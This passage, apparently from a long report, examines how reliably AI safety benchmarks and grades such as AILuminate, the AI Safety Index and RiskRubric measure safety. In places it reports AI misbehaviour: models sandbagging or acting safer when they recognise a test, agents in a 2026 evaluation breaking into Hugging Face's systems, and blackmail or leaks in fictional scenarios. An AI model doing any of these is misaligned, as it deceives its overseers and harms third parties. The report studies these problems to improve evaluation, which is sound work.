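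The simple formula works badly when there are only a few violations. A common alternative, the Wilson interval, gives 0.51% to 1.77% for the test with 1,000 prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on defences against attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, reports Wilson intervals for safety rates on test sets of 500 to 1,400 dialogues. One of its results comes from only 300 dialogues, which shows in its wider interval.

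If a test finds no violations, the simple formula gives a margin of zero, which can't be right. If the true rate were 0.1%, the probability of finding no violations in n prompts would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 prompts. An issuer therefore needs about 3,000 prompts without a violation to support a claim that the rate is under 0.1%.

AILuminate's full test is large enough for that, but its tests of single hazard categories have only 1,000 prompts each. A system with a true violation rate of 0.3% on weapons would have about a 20% chance of producing at most one violation, which would earn it an Excellent in that category.

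### Prompts that resemble one another

These calculations assume that every prompt adds new information. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that testers often generate prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrases. A model that gives an unsafe answer to one version of a request is more likely to do so for the others, so a thousand related prompts provide less information than a thousand unrelated ones. AILuminate's suppliers, for example, could submit variants of their own original prompts as long as these weren't essentially the same.

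The standard correction replaces the number of prompts with a smaller, effective number:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ measures how similar the results within a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If 12,000 prompts come in families of ten and ρ is 0.2, they give about as much information as 4,300 independent prompts. The interval around 0.95% widens to between 0.66% and 1.24%. If ρ were 1, they would give only as much information as 1,200 independent prompts.

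Several responses to the same prompt are related in the same way. The model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those responses were bad. Dividing 4 by 1,640 gives 0.24%, which is too low because at least one prompt drew bad responses about half the time. The share of bad responses matters most to users, but it can't be calculated from the card.

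*ShallowDefend* uses a clustered bootstrap to account for related dialogues when calculating the interval around its overall average. This method repeatedly draws whole groups of related dialogues at random from the results, recalculates the average each time, and uses the spread of those averages as the interval.

### The same prompt, a different response

Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured the effect on Llama 3.1 8B by collecting 20 responses to each prompt with different temperatures and random seeds. The verdict from a single response matched the majority verdict from all 20 for 92.5% of prompts, and using three responses raised this to 95%.

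A violation rate based on single responses should be off by less than 7.5 points, because some errors make the model look safer and others make it look worse, so they partly cancel. The majority verdict is also an imperfect standard, since it counts a prompt as safe even if 8 of 20 runs produce a forbidden response. One response to each of many prompts is a fair way to estimate an overall violation rate, but an issuer needs several responses to the same prompt to make a claim about that prompt, such as a request for a nerve agent.

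At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same response every time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) first tested its models this way, as benchmarks commonly do. All of them scored well, and several had no failures on a large majority of the prompts. The paper used these results only as a starting point, then tested the same prompts with repeated sampling. A grade based on a test at temperature zero would probably survive a retest with the same settings, but customers may use the model at a higher temperature. Ghosh and colleagues require tests to use the settings that users get by default or that the developer clearly recommends.

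Some benchmarks report intervals based only on repeated runs of the same prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) advises readers to treat these as lower bounds on the uncertainty, because they leave out how results would vary with other prompts. OpenAI acknowledges in its system cards that resampling attempts at the same problems "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Even an interval that accounts for the choice of prompts can be too narrow if it ignores disagreement between judges.

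### How evaluator mistakes change a ratio

More prompts reduce sampling error, but they don't help if the evaluator keeps making the same mistakes. Suppose an evaluator flags 1% of acceptable responses as violations and misses 10% of real violations. The observed rate is then

observed rate = 0.9 × true rate + 0.01 × (1 − true rate)

For a system and a reference system that each answer 12,000 prompts, this gives:

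| | System | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 0.5% | 2% |
| Real violations | 60 | 240 |
| Real violations flagged | 54 | 216 |
| Acceptable responses flagged | about 119 | about 118 |
| Observed violation rate | 1.445% | 2.78% |

The system actually produces a quarter as many violations as the reference, which would earn a Very Good from AILuminate, but the observed ratio is 0.52, so it gets a Good. About two thirds of the responses counted as its violations are acceptable.

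Adding a similar number of false alarms to both results pulls their ratio towards 1, even though the evaluator treats both systems the same way. The ratio therefore understates how much better or worse a system is than the reference. A system with a true violation rate of 7% has 3.5 times as many violations as the reference and should be graded Poor, but its observed ratio is 2.6, which is Fair. No system can be graded Excellent, since even one with no violations would appear to have a rate of 1%.

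An issuer that knows the two error rates can undo the damage:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

For the system, this is (0.01445 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 0.5%. But the issuer has to know the false-alarm rate very precisely, and the safer the system is, the more human checking this takes. If the evaluator had flagged ten of 1,000 responses that people judged acceptable, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate would be about 0.4% to 1.6%. The corrected violation rate is 1.2% at the low end of that interval and below zero, which is impossible, at the high end.

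### AILuminate's accuracy

Ghosh and colleagues consider evaluator error the largest source of error they have observed, though they allow that the others may also be substantial. They designed the evaluator to miss as few violations as possible, because most of the tested systems have had safety training and rarely produce any. As a result, the evaluator has a high rate of false alarms and probably overcounts violations.

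The two error rates give an upper and a lower bound for each system's score. The range between these bounds can span several grades, and it widens as the number of violations rises. The matching bias in the reference system reduces the effect on grades, but as the example shows, the remaining effect can still change a grade.

Ghosh and colleagues do not state either error rate in the text, so readers can't apply the correction. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes the evaluator's accuracy as "acceptable". A checklist in the appendix to Ghosh and colleagues' paper says that the evaluator reliably has a low rate of rejecting acceptable responses, which is hard to reconcile with the high false-alarm rate in the main text. Perhaps the two passages use different standards for what counts as low, and stating the two error rates would have made this clear.

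MLCommons also keeps the models in its evaluator secret. This is reasonable, because a developer could otherwise use the evaluator as a filter and get a perfect score without a perfectly safe system. Publishing the evaluator's error rates would reveal much less than naming the models.

The human verdicts are imperfect too. Three people labelled each response in the evaluator's training data, and the majority label was used. Ghosh and colleagues would like to give labellers clearer instructions and have more people label each response. They also want to estimate evaluator error better and analyse the other sources of error.

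### Checking a test without correct answers

Measuring an evaluator's error rates requires responses that people have already labelled, and many buyers have none for their language or field. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) proposes three checks that need no labels: whether the test can distinguish a safer model from a less safe one, whether the score depends mainly on the tested model, and whether the score stays stable when the test is repeated.

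They tried the checks on their own tool, SimpleAudit, which uses three language models: the model being tested, an auditor that plays the user and probes it over several turns, and a judge that rates the conversation from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4 (the safest outcome). The score is the average rating converted to a scale of 0 to 100. The tool also reports the share of conversations rated 0.

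The main experiment used eight Norwegian scenarios and three sizes of the open model Qwen3.5, with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. Each size came in a normal version and an "abliterated" one, with the tendency to refuse removed. The experiment also varied the auditor and the judge, and included ten runs of every combination.

With the two largest local models as auditors and judges, normal models of every size tested outscored their abliterated versions in at least 89% of comparisons between runs. This shows that the test detects the loss of refusals, which is only one way for a model to be unsafe.

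For the second check, the researchers calculated the share of the variation in scores that each role accounted for after setting aside the effects of the other two. The share was 0.52 for the tested model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. (These shares have different bases, so they needn't add up to 1.) The tested model had the largest effect, but the other two had enough effect that scores from different auditors or judges aren't comparable.

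The evidence that scores are stable is weaker than it looks. For the normal models, the score from one run differed from the ten-run average by a mean of 8.3 points, while the average of nine runs differed by only 0.9. Gautam and colleagues conclude that scores settle to within about one point. But the nine runs were among the ten, and leaving out a run that is 8.3 points from the average moves the average by 8.3 / 9, or about 0.9 points, however unstable the test is. If the runs are independent, two separate sets of ten would typically differ by about 4 points on a single scenario. The average over all the scenarios should vary less, so large differences between models can still be meaningful.

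The local judges differed widely in how often they gave a mild rating or a pass to a conversation that GPT-5, used as the standard, had rated as a critical or high-severity failure. The smallest judge did this 44% of the time, and the two largest about 10%. GPT-5 did it 4% of the time when it rated the same conversations again. These rates measure disagreement with GPT-5, so they don't count mistakes that GPT-5 shares with the local judges.

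A more capable auditor isn't always better for comparing models. A weak one doesn't put enough pressure on the tested model, but with GPT-5 as auditor, all the normal models scored so low and so close together that the differences between them disappeared.

In a case study with 36 scenarios, the researchers compared two families of models that a Norwegian public agency might consider, Borealis and Google's Gemma 3. Borealis had the higher average at all four sizes, by 0.8 to 14.2 points, but the smallest lead was within the variation between runs. The largest Borealis model scored 43.7 and the next largest 42.3, a difference well below the standard deviations between runs (5.0 and 4.4). A grade boundary at 43 would have separated these two models despite very little evidence that one was safer.

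The largest Borealis model had fewer critical failures than the largest Gemma (15.3% against 22.8%) but more in the language category, which complicates the ranking further. Gautam and colleagues therefore advise buyers to consider all the separate results and their uncertainty instead of reducing them to a ranking.

### Silent updates and repeated attempts

A correct grade can also be out of date within a month, because a developer that serves a model through an API can change the model without changing its name or version. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the threats to AILuminate, and their main remedy is to retest every system periodically. They also forbid developers to advertise a grade for a system whose weights, standing instructions or safety features differ from those tested.

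A retest can reveal a silent update only if the result changes by more than chance would explain. If a system's rate goes from 0.95% to 1.1% on 12,000 prompts, there may have been no update, even though the rate has crossed the grade boundary. A rise to 1.3% would be hard to explain by chance. Retesting with the same prompts makes the comparison more precise but gives a developer more opportunity to train on them. MLCommons therefore plans to add new prompts periodically and check whether systems do better on the old ones.

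Developers could also exploit chance by retaking the test until they like the result. A system with a true rate of 1.05% has about a 30% chance of scoring 1% or less on 12,000 prompts. With three attempts on new prompts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. MLCommons doesn't allow evaluation on demand, which makes this harder.

### Grades based on estimates

An issuer that compares many models on many measurements will usually find some results missing. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) compiles public evidence on ten models under seven indicators, such as resistance to a single attack, resistance to 100 attempts, and transparency. Of the 70 results, 13 are estimates. The paper presents the results as an illustration and doesn't rank the models.

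Five of the 13 estimates are for xAI's Grok 4, including all four results in its core safety score: 0.80 for a single attack, 0.22 for 100 attempts, 0.72 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 0.45 for privacy. Their average, 0.548, puts Grok 4 seventh of the ten. It would be last if all four estimates were too high by 0.1, and sixth if they were too low by 0.1, so three decimal places suggest far more precision than the score has.

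The number of estimates is unclear. A second table in the paper, on where the evidence came from, labels 27 results as estimated and five as a mixture of reported and estimated values. For resistance to 100 attempts, the first table marks one result as an estimate and the second marks eight. Ulurmak and Kurban explain that the two sets of labels mean different things, since a composite can contain both kinds of evidence, but readers still can't easily tell which of the eight numbers were measured.

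They recommend several checks for data like these but don't report the results. One is multiple imputation, which fills each gap many times with different plausible values and recalculates the scores each time. If a model gets the same grade almost every time, the missing result hardly matters. Another is to compare only models with complete data, though that could leave very few to compare.

### What an issuer should publish

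An issuer could give readers most of what they need in a few lines. For the system with a rate of 0.95%, they might look like this:

| Item | Published result |
|---|---|
| Violation rate | 0.95%, with a 95% interval of 0.78% to 1.12% |
| Probability of each grade | Very Good 71%, Good 29% |
| Grade | too close to call between Very Good and Good |
| Tested system | exact model version, settings and filters |
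| Test | date, version of the prompts and version of the evaluator |
| Errors not included | related prompts, evaluator mistakes, uncertainty in the reference rate |

The last line matters because the interval covers only sampling error. An issuer that has measured its evaluator's mistakes can include them, which will usually move the probabilities closer together. It should also publish the false-alarm and miss rates and mark every estimated result. Gautam and colleagues would also have it report the number of repeated runs, the versions of any auditor and judge, and what the result does not establish. The Future of Life Institute could calculate similar probabilities for its company grades from the spread of its reviewers' marks, without naming the reviewers.

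Ghosh and colleagues' checklist already includes displaying uncertainty estimates prominently alongside the results. The harder step is to withhold a single grade when the evidence doesn't support one. An issuer could decide before the test to print a single grade only if its probability is at least 90%. With a boundary at 1% and 12,000 prompts, the issuer would then withhold a single grade for observed rates between about 0.88% and 1.12%. With 1,000 prompts, the range would be about 0.6% to 1.4%.

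This rule also has a sharp cutoff, so a system at 0.87% would get "Very Good" and one at 0.89% would get "Very Good or Good". That is a much smaller penalty than losing a whole grade. Buyers who want a simple answer may find the wording frustrating, but if their pass line is Good, either grade is a pass. The uncertainty affects the decision only when one of the two grades passes and the other fails. In that case the buyer most needs to know about it, and a single grade would hide it.

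## Checking whether a grade measures safety

A test can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. If an issuer relabelled a chemistry exam as a safety test, models would get the same grades on a retest, but the grades would still measure chemistry knowledge. A test is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) use a strict definition from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits, under which a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause the differences in scores.

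Nobody can directly check whether a grade measures something as broad as safety, but an issuer can look for four signs that it does. The grade should separate safety from general capability, and independent graders of the same thing should roughly agree. Results should hold outside the test, and models with better grades should go on to do less harm.

### How much of a safety score is capability

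Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. Their paper's title, *Safetywashing*, is their word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. To measure capability, they took the results of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis to combine the twelve results into the weighted sum that varied most between models. This sum accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results, and they used each model's value as its capabilities score.

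They then compared the ranking by capabilities score with the ranking on each safety benchmark, always counting a higher score as safer. Their measure was the Spearman correlation, which is 100% for identical rankings and −100% for reversed ones. Without ties, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

for n models. The invented models rank P, R, Q on the knowledge exam and P, Q, R on resistance to attack. Two of them differ by one rank, so the correlation is 1 − 12/24, or 50%, though three models are far too few to conclude anything.

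Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly is hard to tell apart from a capability test. Ren and colleagues counted correlations under 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
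| MT-Bench | giving replies that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | behaving ethically in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, chemistry | lacking hazardous knowledge | −81.1% |
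| WMDP, cybersecurity | lacking hazardous knowledge | −86.0% |
| WMDP, biology | lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

Scores on around half the benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. More capable models were better at recognising what is ethical, but they didn't behave more ethically in the games.

The hazardous-knowledge scores correlate negatively with capability because stronger models know more and Ren and colleagues inverted the scores. They rightly conclude that these tests are not prone to safetywashing, since a developer can't raise an inverted score by building a more capable model. But a correlation of −87.5% is as strong as one of 87.5%. If an issuer averaged ETHICS with the inverted biology test, the two correlations would largely cancel, and the composite could look independent of capability even though both parts mostly measure it. An issuer therefore has to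 check each component separately.

The choice of metric can also bring capability into a score. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, has two parts, and lower is better:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Here accuracy means the share of correct answers among those given with the same confidence. A model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is 99% confident and right 90% of the time is overconfident, but it gets a better (lower) score of 0.0081 + 0.09, or about 0.10. Across the chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. A measure based only on the first part of the score, which reflects calibration, had a correlation of 20.1%.

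These correlations describe one group of models and don't show that capability caused the safety results. Newer models are often more capable and have had more safety training, so either could explain a high correlation. Rank correlations also ignore the size of differences. If four models score 60, 61, 62 and 63 in order of capability, the correlation is 100%, but the scores differ by at most 3 points, and a training method that added 20 would still stand out. A comment on *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, a post about the paper, makes a similar point.

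### Later tests of the link

The models tested in *Safetywashing*, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are long out of date. More recent studies used other benchmarks, so they neither replicate nor refute the figures above, but they also find that the link between safety and capability varies from test to test. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked near the top but was also among the models most likely to take dangerous actions.

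Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that the link between safety scores and general capability can vary even within one test. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Across 20 models, R-Judge's main metric, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records labelled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16. The second correlation was 0.85 across the first nine models, so results from a handful of models can be very misleading.

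F1 has a worse problem. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. A program that labelled every record unsafe would catch all the unsafe ones and be right 52.7% of the time, for an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

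A model can also look safe because it is incapable. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate a smartphone at moments when the next tap could cause harm. In one case, a user asks for a song and the app shows a paid subscription page. The safe action is to ask the user before paying, and the unsafe one is to subscribe without asking. An agent that taps somewhere irrelevant avoids harm without showing any judgement.

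| Agent | No unsafe action | Safe action | Unsafe action | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.1% | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 90.5% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.6% | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 75.4% | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% |

An issuer that counted only unsafe actions would rank AutoGLM just above Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though Gemini chose the safe action more than three times as often. AutoGLM could lose this advantage as soon as its developer made it better at using a phone.

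### When more capability does make a model safer

A fair objection to *Safetywashing* is that a safety improvement still matters when it comes from greater capability. If a larger model repeats fewer medical myths, its users are better off, whichever team at the company was responsible. Ren and colleagues partly agree: if a benchmark captures a desirable property and correlates with capability, they expect that property to improve in more capable models. They advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist.

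The source of a higher score matters more when a developer claims credit for its safety work. Suppose models as capable as R typically score 80 on a truthfulness test and R scores 82. A buyer benefits from the full 82, but the developer can claim credit for at most the two points above what is typical. The source also matters when someone infers that overall risk has fallen. The extra capability that led the model to repeat fewer medical myths may also have given it more hazardous knowledge, which a grade based only on truthfulness would not measure.

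### Tests that share a name

Safety benchmarks often disagree about which models are safer, even when they are meant to test similar things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that those with the same capability label tend to rank models alike, while those with the same safety label do not. The paper doesn't take this as evidence that the benchmarks are badly built, because many safety concepts may have several dimensions.

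Stewart and colleagues examined whether HELM Safety, a leaderboard that averages five benchmarks, measures one tendency to refuse harmful requests, and found several dimensions within a single benchmark. On three of the four relevant benchmarks, almost every model passed almost every item. Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, separated the models. About half of its 400 items are direct harmful requests, a quarter place the request in a longer scenario, and a quarter ask for copyrighted text.

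Statistical models were fitted to 80% of the HarmBench results and used to predict the rest. The best version with a single underlying trait had a prediction error of 0.322, while a version with a separate trait for each of the three kinds of item had an error of 0.258. HarmBench therefore doesn't seem to measure one tendency in these 81 AI models. This matters to buyers because models with very different failures can get the same score. A model that fails every copyright item and passes everything else scores 75%, as does a model that passes every copyright item but fails a third of the others, some of which concern chemical and biological harm.

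Safety benchmarks for AI agents also rank models differently. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve recent models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that the rankings agreed, although twelve models are too few to detect modest agreement. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ranks 26 small models on five sets of safety tests, and a model that does well on one set may rank much lower on another.

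Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but was the worst at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model may score better. Still, AgentHarm agreed fairly well with a separate jailbreak test, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, and an issuer that used that name for its result would set more realistic expectations than one that called it "safety".

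### Two graders of the same companies

The AI Safety Index gives Anthropic a C+, while SaferAI gives Anthropic's safety framework 34%, a failing grade in most schools. SaferAI's full report, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), gives a median score of 18% and a lowest score of 8%, for Cohere.

| | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | SaferAI's ratings |
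|---|---|---|
| Subject | the conduct of nine companies | the written frameworks of twelve companies |
| Criteria | 37 indicators in six domains | 65 weighted criteria in four dimensions |
| Standard | reviewers' judgement against a grading scale | risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 34% |

Most of the difference comes from what the two graders assess and how strict their standards are. Seven of the twelve companies SaferAI graded scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. A company that has an internal auditor but doesn't mention one in its framework would still lose those marks. In the AI Safety Index, frameworks are only one of six domains, so a company can make up for a vague framework with good conduct in other domains.

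The grades also come from different dates, so two graders could disagree about a company simply because they looked at it six months apart. Between the winter and summer editions of its index, the Future of Life Institute moved xAI from fourth place to seventh and Meta from sixth to fourth.

Both put Anthropic first, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the index takes its framework indicators from SaferAI. Agreement would be better tested if two teams scored the same documents on the same criteria without seeing each other's scores. Stelling and colleagues have made this easier by publishing quotations and reasons for all 780 of their scores.

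### A lesson from sustainability ratings

Investors have the same problem with ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six rating agencies and traced 56% of their disagreement to measurement (assessing the same attribute differently), 38% to scope (considering different attributes) and only 6% to weight (disagreeing about an attribute's importance).

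The same kind of split works for safety grades. Suppose a second issuer tests model R with weaker attacks, adds an honesty test, and gives attacks half the weight.

| Step from the first issuer to the second | R's score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| First issuer: violations 99, resistance 40, equal weights | 69.5 | |
| Measurement: weaker attacks raise resistance to 60 | 79.5 | +10 |
| Scope: add honesty, on which R scores 90, with equal weights | 83 | +3.5 |
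| Weight: half for resistance, a quarter for each of the others | 77.25 | −5.75 |

With a pass line of 70, R fails with the first issuer and passes with the second. The second issuer's weights count against R, so a buyer who compared only the weights would expect the opposite result. The number of points attributed to scope and to measurement depends partly on the order of the steps. If the honesty test came first, scope would account for 6.8 points and measurement for 6.7.

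Nobody seems to have published such a split for real AI safety grades. Scope may well matter more for these grades than for ESG ratings, since one issuer grades chat responses and another grades whistleblowing policies. But the ESG figures give reason not to expect too much from agreement on weights.

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a firm influences the scores it gives that firm in specific categories. The AI Safety Index could show the same effect, because one reviewer may grade the same company in several domains. The institute could test for it by comparing those grades with grades from reviewers who see only one domain and don't know the company's name, though it would be hard to disguise a company as well known as OpenAI.

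### New conversations, users and prompts

Even if graders agreed, they might all be testing under conditions that differ from ordinary use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) found in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that 143 of the benchmarks they reviewed, or 68%, rely on single exchanges, as AILuminate does. Such tests would miss a chatbot that encouraged someone's delusion over fifty messages if each reply looked polite and harmless on its own.

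The same response can also be safe for one person and unsafe for another. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money. Without any information about the user, an evaluator model rated the answers 5 out of 7, or safe. Given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with low income, chronic illness and little support, it rated the same answers 3, or somewhat unsafe.

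Including up to five facts about the user in the prompt did not close this gap, even when professionals had chosen the facts as the most relevant to safety. The exact scores are uncertain because the researchers didn't check the evaluator against a large set of human ratings. But the result suggests that a single grade for an average user can overstate how safe a model is for the people most at risk.

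New prompts can produce a very different ranking of models. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares 24 models on existing safety tests and on newly generated prompts. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was −0.016. Tau is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Without ties, −0.016 means that the rankings matched on about 49% of pairs, so the old ranking predicted the new one no better than chance. The new prompts are also an imperfect standard, because the selection favoured difficult prompts that separated the models well.

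### Training to the test

A model may do well on old prompts because it was trained on them. Its developer may have included published prompts deliberately, or collected them by accident with other text from the web. According to surveys cited by Ulurmak and Kurban, such exposure can make a model appear to generalise better than it does. It is good to train a model to refuse requests for poison recipes, but a problem arises if it learns to refuse only the wordings in the test.

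An issuer can reduce this risk by keeping its official prompts hidden and publishing a separate practice set. But testing a model through an API sends the hidden prompts to the developer's servers, so the issuer has to rely on the developer not to use them.

Comparing results on old and new prompts, as MLCommons plans to do, can reveal training on the published prompts. Suppose a model gives forbidden responses to 1% of 1,000 published prompts and 4% of 1,000 new ones. The 95% interval for the difference is about 1.6 to 4.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the new prompts may be harder. If an older model, trained before the issuer published any of the prompts, gives forbidden responses to 5% of each set, training on the published prompts becomes the more likely explanation.

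### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes experiments in which models did worse in evaluations than in other settings, a pattern called sandbagging. On a test of hazardous capabilities, sandbagging would make a model look less dangerous than it is. On a test of behaviour, a model could look safer by refusing requests that it would answer outside the test.

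Hidden prompts don't solve this, because a model can recognise the style of a test without having seen its questions. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and never mistakes a real user for a tester. Then

violation rate in use = observed rate / (1 − share of test prompts it recognises)

If a model commits no violations on prompts it recognises as tests, an observed violation rate of 1% implies a rate in use of 2% when it recognises half of the prompts and 10% when it recognises nine tenths. This is close to a worst case, because a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. An issuer could check whether the behaviour changes by sending the same requests with and without signs of a test, such as obviously fictional names, and comparing the violation rates. Ulurmak and Kurban say that claims about test awareness need explicit conditions, denominators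 and scoring procedures.

A buyer can't tell from a low violation rate on fixed prompts how much it would cost a determined attacker to find a prompt that causes a violation. FAR.AI's 2026 leaderboard is meant to measure that cost.

### Whether grades predict harm

No published study seems to have tested whether models or companies with better safety grades went on to have fewer incidents. The closest evidence compares tests with other tests. Wang and colleagues, for example, compared safety scores with how often models chose to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios. They acknowledge that none of their outside measures estimates harm in real use.

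Credit ratings are easier to check than AI safety grades, because an agency can count how many borrowers in each grade fail to repay. Berg points out that ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome to check against. AI safety grades also lack one, because they cover harms as different as fraud, bad medical advice and an escaped agent. Without data on outcomes, even a large improvement in a score is hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues note that cutting a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 doesn't necessarily halve users' exposure to harm.

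The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict how a system will behave in the real world. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. The study shows that a good score doesn't rule out harm, but models with poor scores might have done much worse.

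During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Grades for chat responses, such as AILuminate's, did not cover this kind of behaviour, so even a perfect grade would have been no evidence that such an attack wouldn't happen.

A proper study would record grades in advance, define what counts as an incident, and then count incidents relative to use. Suppose a system graded Good has 20 incidents in 100 million conversations, and one graded Fair has 5 in 10 million. The first has more incidents but a lower rate, 0.2 per million against 0.5. Researchers would also have to allow for differences in reporting, because a company that looks hard for incidents and discloses them will seem more dangerous than one that doesn't. Grades can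 also affect how many incidents occur. If hospitals avoid systems with poor grades, those systems will have fewer chances to harm patients.

Serious incidents are also rare. Suppose well-graded systems averaged one every ten years and poorly graded systems averaged one every five. Following 20 systems in each group for a year would produce about two incidents among the well-graded systems and four among the poorly graded ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers would get an answer sooner by starting with frequent, less serious harms, such as wrong medical advice. Tests are also more informative about these harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that for frequent harms, existing public benchmarks could be large enough to support a certification claim.

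## Using a grade in a deployment decision

Nobody has yet shown that AI safety grades predict harm, but companies already use them to decide which models their staff may deploy. The simplest method is to set a minimum score and reject any model that falls below it.

### A minimum score of 75

In *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai* (2025), their launch post on Hugging Face, RiskRubric's backers suggested that teams set a minimum composite score, such as 75, for buying or deploying a model. They mainly wanted to keep the weakest models out of use. At the time, scores ranged from 47 to 94, and 54% of the models had an A or a B. The median was 81, so at least half of the models would have passed a minimum of 75.

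No reason was given for setting the pass line at 75 rather than 70 or 80, and a composite score of 75 can hide a serious weakness. If RiskRubric's composite is a plain weighted mean, a model that scored 40 for Security and 87 for everything else would have passed under the original weights.

According to the post, most models were either well protected or in the middle of the range, with fewer in between. If the gate's threshold of 75 lies in that gap, few models score close enough to it for a small measurement error to change the decision.

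In a reply to a reader, the post's author said that several companies instead use the score to fast-track models above a threshold, and give the others more reviews, extra controls or restrictions on their use. A low score then delays a safe model, which is much better than rejecting it, so the threshold should be higher. If a review costs $5,000 and would catch the problem, and deploying an unsafe model costs $500,000, the company should review any model with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe. It is hard to believe that more than half of all models are that safe for any serious use, so 75 is probably too low for a fast track.

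A company can also set different gates for different uses. In the article by ReversingLabs, Gal Moyal of Noma Security, a RiskRubric partner, recommends A-rated models for highly sensitive applications and C-rated models with additional controls for less risky ones. John Carberry of the security company Xcape suggests that teams refuse any model below a B on the security and privacy pillars. Under his rule, a team would refuse the model that scored 40 for Security, whatever its total.

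Reavis also wants teams to read the pillars separately. In his example, a developer asks to use a new model in a customer chatbot. The security team first checks that the model meets its minimum standards for reliability and privacy, then chooses guardrails to suit its weaknesses. A low transparency score calls for more monitoring, and a model that obeys malicious instructions in a prompt needs stricter checks on what users can send it. Reavis adds that teams can read the transcripts of successful attacks to see whether a model revealed its standing instructions, which may be merely embarrassing, or someone's personal data.

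### What a seller may say about a grade

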